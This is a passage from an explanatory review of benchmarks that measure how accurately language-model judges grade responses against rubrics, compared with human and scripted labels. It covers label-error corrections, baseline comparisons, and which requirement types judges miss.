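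If some labels are wrong, a judge can lose credit for a correct verdict. It can also gain credit for a wrong one, because with only two possible verdicts, a judge and a label that are both wrong agree with each other. Let *a* be the judge's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If the judge's errors are independent of the label errors, both are right on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)*e*. The measured score is the sum:

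measured = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Solving for the true accuracy gives *a* = (measured − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). With *e* = 0.15, GPT-4o's measured accuracy of 0.56 becomes (0.56 − 0.15) / 0.70, or about 0.59, and Gemini 3 Pro's 0.83 becomes about 0.97. A judge that guesses stays at 0.50, and a perfect judge would have a measured accuracy of only 0.85.

Random label errors move every score toward 50%, and they lower the scores of good judges most. These errors can't explain GPT-4o's result, because GPT-4o is so close to guessing that they would lower its score only slightly. The next table repeats the calculation for different shares of wrong labels.

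| Judge | Measured | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 15% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 56.6% | 57.5% | 58.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% | 78.8% | 82.4% | 87.0% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% | 86.7% | 91.3% | 97.2% | over 100% |

The calculation assumes that the annotators' verdicts are correct and that the error rate from the mixed sample applies to HARD. Because the scores are balanced accuracies, it also assumes that "met" and "violated" labels are wrong equally often. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing automated evaluations, gives a more general correction for imperfect human labels that allows the two error rates to differ. It requires the rates at which the labeller accepts correct and incorrect answers. The correction works as long as these rates differ, since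 a labeller that accepted both equally often would provide no information.

Both versions assume independence, meaning that among items with the same correct verdict, the judge is no more likely to err where the label is wrong than where it is right. This is doubtful when the labels come from language models, and the result for o3 adds to the doubt. The formula turns o3's 84.81% into a true accuracy of 99.7%, but o3 was right only 79.9% of the time when the researchers compared it with people on disputed items in their hand-labelled set. The obvious explanation is that o3 as a judge repeats the mistakes it made as a labeller.

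The more pessimistic estimate of the label errors leads to the same conclusion for judges that didn't write labels. If 31% of HARD labels were wrong and the judges' mistakes were independent of those errors, no judge could be expected to score above 69%. Seven of the 12 judges scored higher, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Either the HARD labels are considerably better than that estimate, or these judges make many of the same mistakes as o3 and R1.

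Other tests also suggest that judges share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with cheaper graders it calls decision models, which its subtitle describes as "wrong in the same places". In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges against human labels. They found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding tasks.

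Peng and colleagues consider this overlap surprisingly low, and it does show that most errors are specific to one judge. But it is still well above what independent errors would produce. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by only about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding tasks. Some of the excess may come from wrong human labels, which make two correct judges appear to share an error.

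The effect of shared mistakes is easy to add to the calculation if the score is treated as a plain share of correct verdicts. Let *c* be the share of wrongly labelled items on which the judge makes the same mistake as the label. The true accuracy is then:

*a* = measured + *e*(1 − 2*c*)

If a judge repeats exactly half of the label errors, the two effects cancel and its measured score is correct. If it repeats more than half, the score is too high. With 15% of labels wrong, Gemini 3 Pro's true accuracy could be from 68%, if it repeats every label error, to 98%, if it repeats none. The corrected figure of 97% is near the top of that range, and a true accuracy of 83% or less is at least as plausible. GPT-4o's range is 41% to 71%, which barely overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's, so Gemini 3 Pro is almost certainly the better judge on these items if the 15% is right.

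### Newer judges on a different test

The newest judges in the RubricEval table, GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini 3 models, date from late 2025. In June 2026, Peng and colleagues tested later judges on their own 2,458-item set, RuVerBench. It also uses one-by-one grading, but the responses are much longer: either research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), or full records of a model working on a coding task, which average about 49,000.

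RuVerBench avoids both of RubricEval's main problems. Two groups of people labelled every item independently, and the researchers resolved disagreements by rechecking the evidence. They didn't use disagreement among judges to select the items. They removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, then drew a smaller sample with the same mix of sources. The items are therefore closer to ordinary requirements than to HARD ones, apart from the length of the material.

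| Judge | Research reports | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9% | 77.1% |

These figures are also balanced accuracies, averaged over four categories of requirement in each column. They aren't directly comparable with scores on HARD, but gpt-oss-120b was scored on both tests, which allows a rough comparison. It scored 88.9% on the research reports, close to its 89.55% on EASY. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about half as many errors as gpt-oss-120b on the research reports, and GPT-5.4 made about half as many on the coding tasks. The newer judges are clearly better than gpt-oss-120b, which beat GPT-4o by 20 points on HARD.

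The comparison also supports the suspicion that Claude's score on HARD was pushed down because Claude helped choose the items. On HARD, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 20 points behind gpt-oss-120b. On RuVerBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the direct successor to 4.5, was half a point ahead of gpt-oss-120b on the reports and six points ahead on the coding tasks. Improvements between the two versions and differences between the tasks may explain part of the change. But a swing of 20 points or more is what one would expect if selection had lowered Claude's score on HARD, since Claude did not help choose the items in RuVerBench.

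## How close do judges come to human annotators?

People wrote the labels in RuVerBench, but its reports and coding records are much longer than the chat responses that judges usually grade. Two other test sets from 2026, IF-RewardBench (March) and MCJudgeBench (May), have human labels for ordinary responses. IF-RewardBench also includes scores for a separate group of people who did the same task as the judges, and they beat every model. The people scored 0.755 on Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609. MCJudgeBench has no human score for comparison. Its most accurate judge gave only five more correct verdicts, out of 653, than a judge that always answers "yes".

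### How people labelled IF-RewardBench

Wen and colleagues started with about 24,600 instructions. Some came from 14 existing test sets and a chat platform, and a language model wrote the others by adding requirements to simple requests. Language models scored every instruction for quality and complexity, and the researchers kept only those that scored high on both. People then removed instructions that were ambiguous or contradictory, or that required specialist knowledge. The 842 instructions in the final set are therefore clearer and more demanding than a random sample of user requests. They average 5.4 requirements each and comprise 393 single messages, 202 conversations and 247 instructions with a system prompt.

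For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses. The models ranged from open ones with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Responses by the same model tend to be similar in style and fluency, so a judge gains little by preferring good writing. Preferring long responses doesn't help either, because the better response was the longer one in only 49% of the pairs.

Two annotators independently checked each response against every requirement. An inspector rechecked every verdict they disagreed on and about a third of the rest. Scripts supplied the labels for 218 of the instructions, which came from test sets with their own checking programs. The final set has 6,011 responses and roughly 32,000 labelled requirements, and cost about $15,000 to produce.

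Language models helped choose the instructions and draft the checklists for IF-RewardBench, but no judge's verdict affected the labels or which responses were kept. The benchmark therefore avoids the two problems that complicate RubricEval's HARD scores.

### When one response counts as better

The researchers recorded a preference between two responses only if one did at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one. One instruction is to explain why Algiers is the best place for a vacation, and its system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The checklist splits this rule into three requirements. In the table, A and B are real responses from the test set, and C and D are hypothetical.

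| Response | In double quotation marks | Fewer than two sentences | At least one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one sentence, double quotation marks | Met | Met | Met |
| B: two sentences, single quotation marks | Violated | Violated | Met |
| C: two sentences, double quotation marks | Met | Violated | Met |
| D: one sentence, single quotation marks | Violated | Met | Met |

A is better than each of the others, and C and D are both better than B. Neither C nor D is preferred over the other because each meets a requirement that the other violates, so a judge can rank them in either order without penalty.

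Two annotators then reviewed each preference, and the researchers kept the 71.2% that both accepted. The annotators rejected a pair if, for example, both responses broke a word limit but the supposedly worse one broke it by less. They also rejected pairs in which the worse response was better written. The remaining 9,145 preferences, about 11 per instruction out of some 22 possible pairs, are unusually clear. Judges would probably do worse on unscreened pairs, especially where the better-written response is less compliant, as in LLMBar's Adversarial set.

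### How people and judges scored

Each judge graded one response at a time against the whole checklist and was prompted to be as strict as possible. Responses were ranked by the share of requirements the judge marked as met. For the human score, annotators and inspectors who had not worked on the labels repeated the labelling procedure.

| Grader | Kendall's tau | F1 on met requirements | F1 on violations |
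|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.901 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.519 | 0.897 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.845 | 0.335 |

Without ties, these tau values would mean that people ordered 88% of the recorded pairs correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 80%, GPT-5.1 76% and DeepSeek-V3.2 70%. Checklist scores often tie, so the true shares will differ somewhat.

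The F1 scores also need a baseline. About three quarters of the requirements were met, so a judge that marked every requirement as met would have an F1 of about 0.85 on met requirements, slightly above Llama 3.3. Marking every requirement as violated would give an F1 of about 0.41 on violations, which is better than Llama 3.3 and only moderately worse than DeepSeek-V3.2.

The two F1 scores and the share of requirements met give a rough estimate of how many violations each grader caught. The estimate is rough because the researchers averaged F1 scores calculated separately for each instruction. People caught about 68% of the violations, Gemini 3 Pro 60%, GPT-5.1 54% and DeepSeek-V3.2 37%. All four wrongly failed between 4% and 8% of the met requirements. The judges differ from people mainly in missing more violations, even when the prompt asks them to be strict.

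People missed about a third of the violations. Some labels are probably debatable, and some requirements are hard to check by eye. Scripts labelled 78 of the 202 conversations, a larger share than for the other two types of instruction, and people had their lowest tau (0.714) on conversations. A person counting words can easily disagree with a script, though conversations may also be harder to grade for other reasons.

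In other ways, the comparison favors people. The human score comes from a team in which an inspector corrected disagreements, so one annotator alone would probably score lower. The team also followed the same procedure as the people who wrote the labels, and may have interpreted vague requirements the same way. Gemini 3 Pro could be closer to a typical annotator than the 0.146 gap in tau suggests, but the test doesn't include a score for individual annotators, so the size of this effect is unknown.

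The gap between people and Gemini 3 Pro is wider for ranking responses than for finding violations, where their F1 scores differ by 0.063. This may be partly because people grade more consistently. The judge graded each response in a separate call, so it might accept a borderline tone in one response but reject it in another. A person who grades all eight responses can apply the same standard to each, and a standard that is too lenient distorts the ranking less if it is applied consistently.

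### Ranking without a checklist

Wen and colleagues also had judges compare whole responses without a checklist. For each instruction, the judge saw every pair of responses and chose the one in each pair that followed the instruction better. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with Elo scores, a method used to rate chess players from their wins and losses.

Without the checklist, average tau fell from 0.572 to 0.513 for Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.519 to 0.456 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.395 to 0.288 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers didn't run Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 without it. The drop depended heavily on the type of instruction. Each cell in the next table gives tau with the checklist and then without it.

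| Judge | Single messages | Conversations | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 |

Without the checklist, two of the four judges did slightly better on single messages and GPT-5 mini did about the same, but all four did clearly worse on conversations and system prompts. A single message has all the demands in one place, whereas in a conversation a judge without a checklist also has to work out which earlier demands still apply.

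In the Algiers instruction, the system prompt requires one sentence in double quotation marks, but the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The test's rule gives the system prompt priority, so response A is correct. Gemini 3 Flash chose A, but GPT-5 mini and GLM-4.6 wrongly chose B, which did what the user asked. The checklist lists only the system prompt's requirements, so a judge that uses it doesn't have to resolve the conflict.

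Fifty of the 247 system-prompt instructions come from IHEval, a test set in which such conflicts are frequent. On these 50, GLM-4.6 had a tau of −0.568 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had −0.474, so both judges' rankings were closer to the reverse of the correct order than to the correct order. Without these 50, DeepSeek-V3.2's tau on system prompts would rise from 0.208 to about 0.38, most of the way to its score with a checklist. The comparison prompt may have encouraged the mistake, since it asked which assistant "follows the user's instructions better". Much of the drop on system prompts therefore comes from how the judges prioritize conflicting instructions, which one more sentence in the prompt might correct.

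Eight reward models did worse than the best general models. Reward models are trained to evaluate responses, usually so that another model can learn from their scores. The best of the eight, Skywork-Reward-V2, reached a tau of only 0.133, and the others scored between 0.020 and 0.124. On LLMBar's Adversarial set, Skywork-Reward-V2 was right 88.1% of the time, the same as DeepSeek-V3.2. It can evidently recognize a response that answers the wrong question, but this helps little when eight similar responses differ by one or two requirements.

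Wen and colleagues attribute the reward models' low scores to poor generalization, but size matters as well. Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters, beat both general models of that size, Qwen3-8B (0.097) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.000), and even Llama 3.3 70B (0.054). Specialized training seems to have helped, though not enough to match much stronger general models.

### Picking the best of eight responses

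A benchmark for judges is useful only if a high score predicts good results in practice. Judges are commonly used for best-of-8 selection, where a model writes eight responses and the judge picks one. Wen and colleagues tested judges on this task with 300 new instructions from a chat platform. One of the 16 models answered each instruction eight times, and annotators labelled every response against a checklist. Fifteen judges then picked the best response to each instruction by comparing whole responses. The 12 general models among them also made picks using the checklist. A judge's result was the average share of requirements that its picks met.

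When judges compared whole responses, the results ranged from 79.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 85.7% for GPT-5 mini. Of the 105 possible pairs among fifteen judges, IF-RewardBench put 96 in the same order as the best-of-8 results, and LLMBar's Adversarial set put 85 in the same order. IF-RewardBench is the better predictor, but part of its advantage may come from having labels produced by the same annotation procedure as the best-of-8 test. A judge that shares the annotators' standards would do well on both.

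The judges also differ much less in practice than in tau. Llama 3.1 8B had a tau of zero without a checklist, so its picks may have been little better than random, yet the responses it picked met almost 80% of the requirements. Replacing it with the best judge added six percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the strongest judges on IF-RewardBench, might have added more, but neither was included.

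Checklists did not help the judges pick better responses here. Gemini 3 Flash's picks met 85.1% of the requirements with a checklist and 85.4% without one, while GPT-5 mini's met 83.8% with and 85.7% without. Ties probably explain some of this. If a checklist judge gives several responses a perfect score, it has no basis for choosing among them, so the researchers used the average quality of the tied responses. Comparing pairs usually produces a single winner. A checklist may therefore be better for ranking a full set of responses than for finding the best one.

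### MCJudgeBench and the judge that always says "yes"

Lee and colleagues took 141 English instructions from InFoBench and ComplexBench and had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, write one response to each. The researchers chose a small model because a stronger one would have met nearly every requirement and left few violations for judges to find. Annotators labelled 555 of the 653 requirements "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial".

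The next table shows the results with reasoning turned on for every model except the two open ones. It also includes a hypothetical judge that always answers "yes".

| Judge | Correct verdicts (of 653) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 560 | 85.8% | 0.598 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (no reasoning) | 557 | 85.3% | 0.529 |
| Always "yes" | 555 | 85.0% | 0.306 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 554 | 84.8% | 0.603 |
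| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 546 | 83.6% | 0.569 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 541 | 82.8% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2 | 528 | 80.9% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (no reasoning) | 503 | 77.0% | 0.441 |

A judge that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 555/653, or 85.0%. Its F1 is 0.919 on "yes" but zero on "no" and "partial", so its macro-F1 is 0.919 / 3, or about 0.31.

A judge that always answers "yes" is more accurate than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro is more accurate than the always-"yes" judge, but the difference could easily be due to chance. All three models score about twice as high as that judge on macro-F1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest macro-F1 of all the judges, but one of the lowest accuracy scores.

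A judge that always answers "yes" gets 555 verdicts correct. Compared with that baseline, a real judge gains one correct verdict for every "no" or "partial" it labels correctly and loses one for every met requirement it marks down. Gemini 3.1 Pro got five more verdicts correct than the baseline. GPT-5.2 got 27 fewer, because it marked down more met requirements than it correctly labelled real failures. GPT-5.2 may have noticed flaws that the annotators missed in some of these apparent errors, but we can't tell how many from the scores alone.

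Which judge is better depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. A developer who wants to find failures for a person to review might accept GPT-5.2's false alarms, but one who uses its verdicts directly as scores would underestimate the model being graded. If both developers looked only at accuracy, they would choose Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware, would seem second best. Lee and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5-4B may also have benefited from grading responses by a model from its own family.

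Macro-F1 is the more informative measure here, but it depends on very few cases. One verdict on a "partial" requirement can change it by about 0.01, so two or three such verdicts could close the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The gap between either of them and the always-"yes" judge is far too large to come from a few verdicts.

### How the two tests differ

People took the same test as the judges in IF-RewardBench, so their scores can be compared directly. MCJudgeBench only measures how closely judges match one set of labels. Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of its instructions and agreed closely, which suggests that people would score higher than these judges, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure a human score.

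The number of violations differs even more than the number of instructions. IF-RewardBench has roughly 8,000 violations by 16 models, while MCJudgeBench has 98 requirements that its single small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, didn't fully meet. Wen and colleagues found that judges rank responses less accurately when a stronger model wrote them. A judge's results on the small model's mistakes may therefore overstate how accurately the judge would grade a leading model. MCJudgeBench also has only one original response per instruction, so it can't test ranking.

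MCJudgeBench has a "partial" label, which IF-RewardBench lacks. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues told annotators to mark a requirement as violated if the response fell short of it in any way, so a response with nine of ten requested items gets the same label as one with none. The "partial" label means MCJudgeBench can show whether a judge recognizes the difference. MCJudgeBench also repeats its gradings under small changes to test whether verdicts are stable.

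The two tests also cover different judges. IF-RewardBench includes no Claude model as a judge, and its strongest judges date from late 2025. MCJudgeBench covers Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026, but its accuracy scores can't be compared with the human scores in IF-RewardBench. These two tests therefore don't show whether Claude is better or worse than Gemini 3 Pro when measured against people.

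### Results for judges from 2026

The gap is much smaller in RuVerBench, which compares newer judges with people. On research reports, Peng and colleagues give a balanced accuracy of 94.5% for people and 94.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On coding tasks, people scored 90.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 was further behind, by about three points on the reports and between five and six on the coding tasks.

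The human figures in RuVerBench may be too high. They appear to be averages for the two groups whose verdicts became the labels. If so, each group was automatically right wherever the two agreed, which was on about 90% of the items. The people in IF-RewardBench had no such advantage because they had not helped write the labels. This would make the judges' near-tie with humans in RuVerBench more impressive.

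Better models only partly explain the smaller gap. Judges in RuVerBench grade requirements one at a time, while those in IF-RewardBench had to return a verdict on every requirement in one call. Peng and colleagues also removed requirements that call for subjective preference, whereas IF-RewardBench keeps requirements about style and persona, which people find difficult too. By the same rough conversion from F1 as before, balanced accuracy on IF-RewardBench would be about 81% for people and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. The best judges therefore match people when requirements are clear and checked one at a time, but fall somewhat short when a wider mix of requirements is graded together.

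Not every recent model comes close to human annotators. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) compared several open models with human labels on 305 requirements from a document-writing test. The humans marked 227 requirements as met and 78 as violated. Given the full request and the full document, Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted 292 of the 305 and caught only 10 violations. Its macro-F1 was 0.541, compared with about 0.43 for a judge that accepts everything. When the researchers showed it only the relevant part of the document, its macro-F1 rose to 0.730 and it caught 33 violations, still fewer than half. The scoring rule may have contributed to the misses, since the judge rated each requirement from 1 to 5 and a 4 was enough to pass.

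Other recent results lack human labels. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b grade the same responses. Any two of these judges agreed on 94% to 96% of the requirements. This doesn't show that they are as reliable as humans, because each judge passed about 90% of the requirements, and a judge that marked every requirement as met would have agreed with any of them about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64. Without human labels, Xu and colleagues couldn't determine which judge was right when they disagreed, or how often all three made the same mistake.

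## Which requirements do judges get wrong?

A judge can be much less accurate on some types of requirement than on others, and its overall score doesn't show which. In RubricEval, GPT-4o graded 79.0% of the requirements about tone correctly but only 61.3% of those about the order of items. That weakness is specific to GPT-4o, since two of the three other judges in the comparison were most accurate on order. But most judges give full credit for partial compliance, and most side with the user when the user contradicts the system prompt.

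### Partial compliance

Lee and colleagues found that most judges graded partly met requirements "yes" more often than "partial". MCJudgeBench has 33 such requirements, so each of these judges graded at most 16 of them correctly. For example, one requirement in RubricEval is that a travel itinerary recommend a length of stay for each destination. If an itinerary did so for only four of its five destinations, the correct label in MCJudgeBench would be "partial".

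The F1 scores are also high on "yes", lower on "no" and lowest by far on "partial". The published totals put an upper limit on the "partial" score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the most even results of the judges that Lee and colleagues compared label by label. Its macro-F1, the mean of its three F1 scores, was 0.637, so the three add up to 1.911. Even if all 112 of its errors involved "yes", its F1 on "yes" would be at least 0.888. That leaves at most 1.023 for the other two labels together, so its F1 on "partial", the lower of the two, was no higher than 0.51. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.34 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.24 for Llama 3.2 3B.

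Lee and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to give too much credit. The prompt may contribute, because it allows "partial" only when there is clear evidence. But a judge that avoided "partial" for that reason could just as easily answer "no", and most answered "yes".

A judge that accepts near misses will pass violations when a test allows only two verdicts. This could explain some of the violations that judges missed in IF-RewardBench, but the share is unknown because that test has no "partial" label.

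### Order, format, tone and persona

Pan and colleagues sorted the requirements in RubricEval into 13 types and measured four judges on each. The table shows plain accuracy on EASY and HARD combined for ten of the types.

| Requirement type | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of items | 61.3% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Task completion | 66.3% | 73.5% | 72.4% | 86.6% |
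| Format | 66.8% | 75.9% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| Quantity | 68.7% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| Conditions | 71.8% | 78.0% | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| Role or persona | 72.0% | 71.1% | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| General quality | 72.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 83.2% |
| Topic | 72.9% | 72.9% | 78.4% | 83.5% |
| Links to earlier turns | 75.6% | 91.0% | 74.2% | 89.0% |
| Tone | 79.0% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
| All 13 types | 71.2% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 86.2% |

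GPT-4o scores ten points lower on requirements about order than it does overall, while the other three judges score higher on them than they do overall. Pan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o has difficulty verifying strict ordering, but they didn't test this. One of the requirements is that a list run from oldest to newest by publishing date, and a judge could also get this wrong because it has the dates wrong. The four scores on order are consistent with a group of 75 items (46 of 75 for GPT-4o), which would give GPT-4o's score a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The 33-point gap between GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b is still much too large to be chance.

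Pan and colleagues describe format as consistently difficult for all four judges and recommend checking it with rules. They compare each judge's accuracy on format with its average on order, quantity and format, and o3-mini's average on those three is high. o3-mini is 3.5 points more accurate on format than on all types combined, and gpt-oss-120b is about the same on both. Only GPT-4o is clearly worse on format, by 4.4 points.

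The three judges other than GPT-4o are about four to six points less accurate on persona requirements than they are overall. GPT-4o is slightly more accurate on them.

Wen and colleagues also compared types of requirement in IF-RewardBench. Judges generally did better on numerical and format requirements than on style and "situation", a category that covers personas and imagined settings. One example of a situation requirement is to answer as an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease whose memories are confused and fragmented. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a judge's verdicts match the labels perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. (The lenient judge in the earlier example of 100 requirements would score about 0.43.)

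The gap between judges and people was also widest for style and situation requirements. Wen and colleagues propose that these requirements need an understanding of social context and don't suit a yes-or-no verdict, but this explanation is untested.

Personas are therefore hard for most judges in both test sets. The results differ for format and for tone, which GPT-4o judged best of all the types in RubricEval.

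The most important difference between RubricEval and IF-RewardBench is probably how they selected their requirements. RubricEval excluded every requirement on which its four base judges initially agreed. Any competent judge can tell whether a response is a bulleted list, so easy format requirements like this would rarely remain. IF-RewardBench kept them. Excluding easy requirements can change which type judges appear to handle better. Suppose 90 of 100 format requirements are obvious and 10 are disputed, while 60 of 100 tone requirements are obvious and 40 are disputed. A judge gets all the obvious cases right, 60% of the disputed format cases and 70% of the disputed tone cases. It scores 96% on format and 88% on tone over all the requirements, but 60% on format and 70% on tone over the disputed ones alone.

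The categories also cover different requirements. RubricEval's example of a format requirement is that the text be formatted as a travelogue video script, so the verdict depends on what the judge thinks such a script looks like. The examples in IF-RewardBench include writing the whole response as JSON (a strict data format) and putting ^ marks around every typo.

The two benchmarks' labels also come from different sources. In IF-RewardBench, scripts supplied some of the count and format labels, while annotators supplied all the style labels. In RubricEval, language models supplied the count and format labels as well as the style labels, so a format label can be wrong because the models misread the layout.

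No judge appears in both comparisons, and the two tests used different measures, so these results don't support a single ranking of requirement types from easy to hard. GPT-4o's scores are a reason to check order and format with code where possible, but they aren't evidence that newer judges have the same weakness.

When Lee and colleagues made small changes to the prompt or the response in MCJudgeBench, several commercial judges were especially likely to change their verdicts on faithfulness, meaning whether a response stays true to the text it was given. About as many of the changed verdicts corrected an error as introduced one.

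### Conditions, sequences and long conversations

Wen and colleagues found that judges did worse on conditional requirements, and on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, than on requirements that simply apply together. An example in IF-RewardBench asks for an introduction to a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, which contains no animal, so the introduction should be in Chinese. A judge has to settle the condition before it can check the language, and if it gets the condition wrong, its verdict on the language will be wrong too.

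RubricEval supports this less strongly than its paper suggests. Pan and colleagues call instructions with this kind of structure the most challenging because most judges had their lowest macro-F1 on them. On HARD, nine of the 12 judges did, but by balanced accuracy only five did worst on these instructions and four did best. The two measures give different results because one label is rare among these items. In the table of requirement types, every judge's accuracy on conditions is also within 1.4 points of its overall accuracy.

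An item in MCJudgeBench shows how a single omission can affect several verdicts. The instruction asks for an age rating for a violent video game, followed by an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The whole response is "R-rated". The annotators marked three requirements as violated: giving an explanation, keeping it within 50 characters and keeping it unemotional. A judge that takes each requirement literally could pass the last two, since a missing explanation has no characters and no emotion. The judge's prompt says that "no" covers anything missing, but it also says to consider each requirement independently.

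Long conversations are a problem mainly for judges without a checklist. With a checklist, Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same F1 on violations in conversations (0.688) as in single messages (0.693), and the other three leading judges did slightly better in conversations. People's F1 dropped from 0.782 in single messages to 0.710 in conversations, leaving them only slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. However, Wen and colleagues found that judges ranked responses less accurately once a conversation reached four turns.

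Judges differ in how well they keep track of a conversation. One requirement in RubricEval is that the model being judged combine two messages into one, so the judge has to go back and find both. On requirements of this type, Qwen3-235B was right 91.0% of the time, far above its overall accuracy, while o3-mini was right 74.2% of the time, well below its overall accuracy.

The number of requirements in an instruction affects judges' accuracy and consistency differently. In IF-RewardBench, judges ranked responses less accurately when an instruction had more requirements. In MCJudgeBench, Lee and colleagues ran each grading five times and measured the share of requirements on which a judge changed its verdict. For most judges, that share was highest for instructions with two requirements. The suggested explanation is that a longer checklist divides the task into narrower questions, which leaves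 less room for doubt. The two results are compatible because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

### When the user contradicts the system prompt

In one IF-RewardBench item, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points marked with asterisks, four sections and at least two words in capitals. The user then asks for a blog post with five bullet points marked with dashes, two sections and no words in capitals. The correct choice is the response that follows the system prompt, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini both chose the other one.

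Gemini 3 Flash listed all five conflicts and correctly identified the rejected response as fully compliant with the system prompt. It chose the other response because that one followed the user's latest request and seemed more useful in practice. Yet in the item about Algiers, the same judge chose correctly on the grounds that system prompts usually have the highest priority, so it evidently applies that rule inconsistently.

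Wen and colleagues report results for 16 judges working without a checklist on the 50 instructions where such conflicts are frequent. Fourteen had a negative Kendall's tau, and the other two were Gemini 3 Flash (0.161) and GPT-5 mini (0.211). Judges also seemed to do unusually badly on two-turn conversations with few requirements, which should be easy, but the researchers traced the drop to these instructions.

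### Responses by stronger models

Wen and colleagues divided the 16 models that wrote responses into four groups: small, medium and large open models, and commercial models. Judges ranked responses from stronger models less accurately. The researchers attribute this to stronger models writing better responses that differ less from one another.

One example requirement is to write ten titles of no more than eight words each. A weak model's eight attempts might range from ten good titles to a handful of long ones, while a strong model's might differ only in whether one title has nine words.

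Ranking can get harder in this way even if the judge is just as good at spotting each violation. Suppose a judge catches 60% of violations, misses them independently and never fails a met requirement. It will tell a perfect response from one with a single violation 60% of the time. If the worse response has three violations, the judge only needs to catch one of them, so it will prefer the perfect response 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Judges' lower ranking accuracy on strong models' responses doesn't prove that those models' mistakes are harder to see.

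The groups also answered different instructions. The final test set has 327 instructions answered by small models and 107 answered by commercial ones. If a model's eight responses to an instruction are equally good, there is no preference to test, so the instructions that remain for the strongest models are probably the ones they found difficult. Some of the effect could therefore come from differences in the instructions rather than in the responses.

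### Grading against a program

All of these breakdowns depend on labels from people or language models, except where scripts supplied the labels. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges against scores computed entirely by a program. The task is tool calling, in which a model carries out a request by running software functions. Five models each received 3,808 requests, with 8 to 19 tools to choose from, and planned which tools to call, with what inputs and in what order. The program compared each plan with a reference plan on four criteria: the choice of tools, the names of the inputs, the order of the calls and how much of the request the plan covered.

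Six judges then scored the same criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the reference plan and once without it. *Alignment* is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's score and the program's. If the program gives 0.67 and the judge gives 1, alignment on that criterion is 67%.

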